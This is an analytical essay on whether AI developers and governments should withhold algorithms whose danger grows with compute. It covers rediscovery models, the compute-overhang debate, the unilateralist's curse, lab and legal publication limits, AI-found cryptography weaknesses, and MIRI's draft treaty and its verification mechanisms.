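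Unlike weights that can be used immediately, an algorithm may be unusable for years until the recipient has enough compute. If that compute arrives *c* years after publication, publication gives the recipient an average of e^(−λc)/λ extra years of use, where λ is the yearly rate at which the recipient would find the method independently. At Commey's baseline rates, immediately usable weights give adversaries 1.05 extra years and defenders 1.43. With a five-year wait for compute, the gains fall to 3 days for adversaries and 16 days for defenders. These rates may overstate how quickly actors would rediscover an algorithm, but any actor likely to find the method during the wait gains little from its publication.

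By contrast, if a less capable actor had only a 2% chance a year of obtaining the method, publication would let them use it about 41 years sooner on average, even if the compute took ten years to arrive, provided that nobody else published the method in the meantime. For a distant hazard, secrecy therefore mainly delays people who would rarely find the method themselves, including both small criminal organisations and small defenders.

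Giving selected defenders an early copy also works better when compute is scarce. If the copy is of model weights, defenders must finish their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, Commey's formula gives defenders an 11% chance of success with a one-year head start, and hardly more with an unlimited one. If adversaries instead had to wait five years for compute, the same defenders would have a 92% chance of finishing first, assuming they could build and test their protections without that compute.

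Other parts of the comparison don't apply to algorithms. An author can't add safeguards to a published algorithm the way a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests. A developer can also keep its algorithm secret while letting defenders use the models trained with it, so defenders would lose less than if the developer withheld the models too.

### The overhang argument

Another argument for publishing early is that it could avoid a hardware overhang. If a powerful method stays secret while the world accumulates chips, capability could jump suddenly once the method gets out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a related argument in 2023 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems generally smarter than humans. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest to reach AGI soon and progress slowly from there, partly because starting early would probably leave "less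 of a compute overhang" (quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*).

Altman was arguing for building AI systems early, not for publishing how to build them. In the same essay he wrote that OpenAI had been wrong to think it should release everything. The argument still applies to scale-dependent algorithms. In the earlier invented example, the new method's gain is 10 at an old-method budget of 10²⁰ FLOP and 100 at 10²⁴. If a developer adopts the method at the lower budget and increases its compute fivefold each year, the gain grows by about 50% a year and reaches 100 after nearly six years. If the method stays secret until then, the developer gets the hundredfold gain all at once.

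Critics reply that using hardware now also leads companies to build more of it. *Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post about proposals to pause large training runs, argues that progress would not fully catch up after a pause, because there would be less investment in chips, chip factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. AI Impacts adds that developers learn from each training run, so a very large run goes better if they did a smaller one the year before.

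One reader of *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that the largest training run could grow 32,000-fold by the end of a three-year pause: 64-fold from better chips, 64-fold from better algorithms and 8-fold from higher spending. The chip estimate looks much too high, because computation per dollar would grow only about 3.3-fold in three years at the 1.49-fold annual rate that Epoch AI measured. Other readers made the stronger point that demand for chips would continue during a pause, because people would still want to run existing models.

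That point matters even more for a single withheld algorithm. A pause on all large training runs might reduce chip sales, but keeping one minor method secret would not noticeably affect them, so the hardware would accumulate anyway. A major method, however, can increase demand for chips. If Google had kept the transformer secret in 2017, companies would probably have bought far fewer AI chips. Publishing such a method early therefore prevents one jump but also speeds up the supply of compute for every later method.

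Some readers of Altman's essay doubted his motives. One suspected that he was justifying what he wanted to do anyway, and another pointed out that he later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the available compute. These criticisms are about Altman's consistency and don't refute his argument.

There is little historical evidence for a jump of this kind. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for technologies that had caught up rapidly after an interruption, and its answer was "No". The LessWrong version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, mentions land speed records as a partial case, but the rapid improvement didn't last. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the looser example of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because many people already had computers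 and modems. This is closer to a new algorithm running on existing hardware than to a technology resuming after a pause, but it shows fast adoption rather than a jump in performance.

AI Impacts considers the overhang worry mainly relevant to limits on training compute and says it "clearly doesn't apply" to slowing the spread of ideas. Whether that is right depends on how "overhang" is defined. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers use the term in several ways and suggests defining it by how quickly the largest training runs could grow, which withholding an algorithm doesn't directly affect. But one of its readers proposed that an overhang exists when a few easily found insights would sharply reduce the compute needed for AGI. Keeping an algorithm secret could create this second kind of overhang, and a leak would then suddenly reduce the compute others need.

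Unused hardware is scarce at present. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reports that leading laboratories fear they have bought too little compute. A laboratory could still produce a jump in capability by moving its existing chips from other work to a much better method. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it, which could delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to 2035. That delay would give defenders five more years to prepare for a method that needs a cluster of that size, but it would also give other researchers five more years to find the method.

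## What limits on publishing have been tried or proposed, and would they catch these algorithms?

Most publication limits tried or proposed so far would not have stopped the transformer paper in 2017. They usually apply to a particular subject or to a finished model, and they don't require anyone to assess how a method's advantage will change with compute. The rules most likely to have caught the transformer either hold back whole categories of work, often for commercial reasons, or take effect later, when someone uses a new method in a large training run.

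The transformer is a useful test of a publishing rule because its inventors had little reason to think it dangerous. Google researchers presented it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate English into German and French. They also tried it on analysing the grammar of sentences, and planned to extend it to images, audio and video. Their results showed that it needed much less training compute than earlier methods, but not how that advantage would grow. A rule would have had to pick this paper out of the thousands of machine-learning papers published that year. Even if a rule had done so, that would not prove that Google should have kept the method secret, since it also has many harmless uses.

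### Voluntary rules

Academic cryptographers tried voluntary review in the early 1980s. In 1978 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had arranged secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications, then let them lapse after protests. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a compromise in which authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes or ask an author not to publish, but the author could refuse. George Davida, a group member who had received one of the secrecy orders, dissented.

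The arrangement worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new encryption methods, and Xerox apparently agreed. But an outside reviewer gave the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The NSA's reviewers knew about attacks that academics had not yet discovered, so they could see the significance of a paper that looked harmless to its author. In AI, the people best placed to make such judgements are employees of the leading developers, because only those companies have tested many methods at large scale. A review panel without them might not recognise a method whose effects appear only at large scale, but including them would show each company its rivals' unpublished work.

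OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known example of cautious release in AI. In February OpenAI announced a language model with 1.5 billion weights but released only a version with 124 million, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had already trained and released a similar model, which they estimated cost about $50,000.

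The staged release of GPT-2 applied only to the model's weights. OpenAI published a paper on its methods at the start, which reported that performance kept rising as the model got bigger. That finding was the most useful part of the announcement for anyone with more compute. OpenAI and others then trained much larger models of the same general design, including GPT-3 in 2020, which had more than 100 times as many weights. A staged-release rule of this kind could not have flagged the transformer, because the models in the 2017 paper that introduced it did little except translate.

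In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, tried to make researchers think further ahead. It recommended that authors discuss possible harms and report the compute they had used, and that research managers review a project's potential consequences early and praise staff who pointed out bad ones. It also recommended that conferences consider consequences during peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

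In 2017 this would probably have produced a paragraph about mistranslation or lost jobs for translators. Reviewers can only judge consequences somebody has thought of. The recommendation on compute is more promising for latent hazards. If authors also had to report results at several compute budgets, reviewers could see whether a method's advantage was growing, although small tests can be a misleading guide to how large the gain will eventually be.

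In 2018 MIRI, which studies the risks of advanced AI, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed by default", so most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody made a case for releasing them. Under this policy, MIRI didn't have to recognize which results were dangerous in order to withhold them. It worried that its work on understanding AI might help others build more powerful systems. It also wanted its staff to think freely without first checking whether each idea was safe to share.

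A rule like this would have covered the transformer, because it covers all research. But it prevents outside criticism, makes recruitment harder, and leaves donors with little to judge. In late 2020 MIRI said that the research it had been keeping private had largely failed to make progress, so the policy's benefits are hard to assess. An institute funded by donations could choose secrecy, but academics whose careers depend on publications could hardly do the same.

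### The unilateralist's curse

Voluntary restraint has a further weakness when several groups hold the same result. If any one of them can publish it, the decision falls to whichever group is least worried. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Even if every group is careful and well-meaning, one may underestimate the danger by mistake and publish.

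Suppose publishing a method would do net harm of 1 unit. Eight groups have the method, and each estimates the value of publishing with a random error whose standard deviation is also 1. A group publishes if its estimate comes out above zero. One group alone would make this mistake about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the eight makes it is:

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁸ ≈ 75%

The joint risk would fall back to 16% if each group published only when its estimate was above about +1. The more groups there are, the more cautious each should be.

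The curse is worse when the estimates are less reliable. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the chance that somebody publishes rises to 95%. This is a problem for scale-dependent algorithms, because researchers may have to guess the effect of a millionfold increase in compute. The calculation assumes that the groups make independent errors. Researchers who read the same papers and share opinions will often make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse.

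Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that groups in this position should talk to one another, follow a majority vote, or defer to a body they all accept. But consulting one another about a secret algorithm requires each group to reveal at least part of what it knows. The opposite error, blocking a beneficial paper, is also possible. If a paper would bring a net benefit of 1 and each of eight reviewers can veto it, the same calculation gives a 75% chance that at least one of them blocks it by mistake.

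Google withheld its quantum circuits, but this achieved little because another researcher soon published equivalent ones. That publication is not clearly an example of the unilateralist's curse, since it may have done more good than harm.

### What leading laboratories publish now

Google has since adopted rules that might well have caught the transformer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members before publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the story. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

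*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the story, describes the controls as a way to keep a competitive advantage. Commercial review can be better than safety review for identifying powerful methods, because a company has good reason to look for methods that will beat its rivals. In 2017, for example, Google already ran a large translation service and could see that the transformer took less compute to train.

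But if the compute used for leading models grows fivefold a year, it grows only about 2.2-fold during a six-month embargo. More than five years passed between the transformer paper and ChatGPT becoming popular, so delaying that paper by six months would have changed little unless the delay had led other groups to work on something else. An embargo also doesn't prevent harm by the company that holds the method.

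OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in some detail in 2020, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. The leading American companies still publish a good deal about safety testing, the inner workings of models, and uses of AI in science, but they mostly don't disclose how they train their best models.

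The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are more open. They have released the weights of leading models with reports that explain many of their methods, but usually not the training data. They have commercial reasons for this too, since outside programmers improve and adopt open models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage and that openness helps attract talented people.

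Open publication in China limits what American secrecy can achieve. A method that a Californian company withholds becomes public as soon as a Chinese laboratory discovers and describes it, as happened with training models to reason. If Chinese developers decided that publishing no longer benefited them, the public would lose one of its main sources of information about how capable models work.

Smaller companies often publish nothing. 许 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), reports on a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis. His team looked at all 317 private AI companies that were worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025, and found 2,077 papers on which a company's own researcher was the first or corresponding author.

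More than half of the companies had no such paper. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers the study counted. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work, so it understates how much they publish.

The same article contains a purely commercial explanation. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still profit because patents protect them, but AI companies gain much less from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, calls the transformer paper a cautionary tale in the industry because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid for it.

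### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Critics object that secrecy harms science and makes companies harder to check. Ioannidis asks how anyone can know that a company's claims are true and reproducible if it has published nothing. Other researchers quoted by 许 say that the lack of papers makes it harder to assess AI's energy use and safety. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the chief executive of a European start-up warns that Google's rules will stifle innovation. Her smaller company would benefit from free access to Google's ideas, but so would academics and safety researchers.

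Companies have offered outside evaluators as a partial substitute for publication. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute or training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives selected evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions. In principle, an evaluator with this access could examine a secret training method and warn the public about its effects without describing it.

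How well this works depends on who controls the report. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised something similar. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

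*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over evaluators' publications as of 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

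Commercial and safety motives are especially hard to separate here. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For a scale-dependent algorithm, the curve showing how its advantage grows with compute is both among the most valuable things a rival could learn and the best evidence that a much more capable model is coming.

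How a company handles other information is some evidence of its motives. A company that cared only about safety, unlike one that cared only about profit, would withhold dangerous findings that had no commercial value, share them with defenders, and publish embarrassing evidence about its own models. Outsiders can most easily check whether a company publishes bad news, so the evaluators' freedom to publish matters a lot.

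OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### What the law allows

The strictest American rule on publishing science concerns nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secret "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" unless the government decided otherwise. People call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this rule as a precedent for restricting AI research.

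Nuclear information is secret because of its subject, so nobody has to predict how dangerous it will become. This works reasonably well for bomb design, which has few civilian uses. A similar rule for AI would need a definition of the dangerous subject. A definition written in 2017 might have covered military robots or hacking tools but is unlikely to have covered translation, and one broad enough to include translation would have covered most of machine learning.

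The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies put secrecy orders on patent applications that affect national security. An order bars the inventor from publishing the invention and may also bar them from using it. Scher and colleagues note that agencies have put hundreds of these orders on patents related to cryptography over the decades. The law could in principle have covered the transformer, since Google applied for patents, but an official would have had to see a translation program as a threat. Anyone who wants to avoid an order can also publish without seeking a patent.

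Under US export law, companies may need a licence to send controlled technology abroad or to share it with a foreign citizen inside the United States (a "deemed export"). But the main export rules exempt information that its owner has published, or intends to publish as ordinary scientific research. A company might therefore need a licence to explain a controlled method to one foreign engineer but not to post it online for everyone. The exemption protects academic science, and it also means that export law does almost nothing to prevent the publication of algorithms that will become dangerous only when more compute is available.

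Governments have sometimes used export law more aggressively. Until 1996 the US government classed much encryption technology as a military item and restricted its spread. In 2020 China began requiring companies to get permission to export certain recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see in an app.

In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech limits all of these rules. The Supreme Court decided in 1971 that newspapers could print a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden required to block publication in advance. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech.

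The closest case to blocking publication of a dangerous algorithm involved *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked the article in 1979, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The judge hesitated even over hydrogen bombs, so a court would presumably want strong evidence before blocking publication of a training method that might become dangerous in ten years.

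American researchers can currently publish a general method for training AI without asking the government, unless the work is classified, is under a secrecy order, or reveals nuclear weapons data. The European Union's AI Act regulates models and systems, and does not require anyone to get permission for a research paper. Employment contracts restrict most people at leading laboratories far more tightly, because they forbid revealing trade secrets. The strongest legal limits on publishing AI methods are therefore ones that companies impose for their own purposes and can lift at any time.

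### AI-discovered weaknesses in encryption

The US government is now considering tighter publishing limits for one subject because of a discovery that closely fits the definition of a latent hazard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which their researchers had found separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat, and do not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

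VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Officials asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it.

The companies promptly told the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and warned the public, but they will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Other defenders can switch without seeing the attack, because the new standards already exist.

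This case also suggests that such a secret may not last. If two companies found the weaknesses independently within months of each other, a third could do the same, especially now that the announcement has revealed where to look. The companies said that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too.

The NSA is considering formal rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit how far customers can use commercial AI systems to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, adds that the agency might get a first look at new findings. This would resemble the review of the 1980s, but with legal force. The headline of Constantin's article quotes a critic who says there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026), in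 *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry and independent experts object that such controls would harm national security.

Rules of this kind would catch a method for breaking codes, because the danger is clear from the subject, but would miss a general training method that later made models much better at breaking codes. The present problem seems to have arisen from general training methods, since the companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased general models.

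### MIRI's draft agreement

The most ambitious proposal would restrict general AI research directly. In November 2025 a MIRI team published the full text of a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues believe that building it with current methods would probably end in human extinction. The treaty would limit the size of training runs:

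| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre.

The limits on research are meant to stop better algorithms from undoing the limits on compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will fall 100-fold in about four years. A run of 10²² FLOP would then produce what had taken 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began, and an unmonitored group of 16 chips could finish that run in about a week. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider doubtful in practice and morally undesirable. They also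 worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic progress and about new approaches to AI that need far less compute than today's.

The treaty's drafters give the transformer as their example of a sudden jump, and use the earlier estimate that it cut compute 7.2-fold. If Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 352-fold at about 10²² FLOP is right, one scale-dependent method could weaken the treaty far more than the drafters allowed for. But a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would also make it illegal to use such a method at the much larger scales where it helps most.

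The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI, or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems"
- ways of spreading training over many places, or otherwise avoiding the limits on compute
- better ways of making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments must monitor, and prohibited work. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help others conduct it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

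The draft leaves unclear whether this rule would have caught the transformer. The 2017 paper might have qualified for the exemption because translation is a particular application. But according to the drafters' notes, the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, and the paper clearly reported such an improvement. Applied that broadly, the rule would have stopped the transformer along with hundreds of minor improvements. It would still have missed a scale-dependent method that looked no better than existing ones in small experiments, unless officials understood why it might improve at larger scale.

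### Checking compliance

A treaty like this would need ways to detect violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding or discouraging secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and sting operations. Twelve are for known organisations, five are for monitored chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

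Pre-publication review is one of the twelve mechanisms. AI companies and other high-risk groups would submit their results before publishing, and officials, probably helped by automated classifiers, would check them for restricted research. Another mechanism would require these groups to register their research plans before starting. Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, which is the problem with a latent hazard.

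Inspectors could avoid most of that difficulty by reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods relevant to advanced AI. They would only have to notice that a method was new and about to be used at scale, without having to recognise its potential when it was first written down, perhaps years earlier. Of the checks described here, only this one takes effect when a latent hazard could start to become dangerous, and it works whether or not the method is already public. However, it can't detect training on chips that inspectors don't know about.

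Scale-dependent methods are also easier to police because researchers need many chips to confirm that a method improves with scale, and large groups of chips are easier to detect than small ones. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. A ban would therefore be better at catching the testing of a scale-dependent method than at catching the original idea.

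A ban could also work without catching everyone. Scher guesses that making this research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative. In the earlier model of delay, if the compute arrives after five years, cutting the rediscovery rate from 0.5 to 0.05 a year would raise the average delay from two months to about 16 years. Applying that result to a ban assumes that discoveries fall in proportion to effort and that the people who continue are no more talented or dangerous than those who stop.

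### Objections to restricting research

The most serious practical objection is that a government could run a secret data centre. Scher considers this the hardest problem and expects it to get worse as AI systems take over more of the research. Today, a secret project needs both chips and rare human experts, whom inspectors can interview. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Leading companies already use AI for much of their research, so a treaty that relied on monitoring researchers might be out of date before countries signed it.

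Governments are also not willing to sign such an agreement now. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose starting with smaller steps. They suggest that a country could begin by restricting the publication and funding of dangerous research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. If only one country did this, its researchers would stop publishing while researchers elsewhere continued, and the unilateralist's curse would apply between countries.

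These restrictions would greatly reduce scientific freedom. Governments would track where certain researchers worked, interview them about their ideas, and punish them for forbidden projects. Scher's list includes lie detectors, although he notes that scientists have not established their reliability. A footnote in the draft treaty suggests that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they hope to keep these restrictions narrow. But a definition that included methods whose danger is still years away could hardly be narrow, and researchers who had done nothing obviously harmful might not know whether their projects were forbidden.

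These powers could also be abused. Scher warns that bad actors could use the checking methods for political repression, to suppress legitimate research, or to spy on people. The draft would initially give control to an executive council made up of the United States and China. Researchers who accidentally discovered something restricted would have to report it to a national agency, which would pass the report to the international body. That body would gradually collect the most dangerous known methods, and the collection would be an obvious target for thieves and a temptation to the body's own members.

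Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing would concentrate power even more. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely and fairly close. In 许's article, Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that AI research may speed up the development of harmful models whether companies publish it freely or keep it secret.
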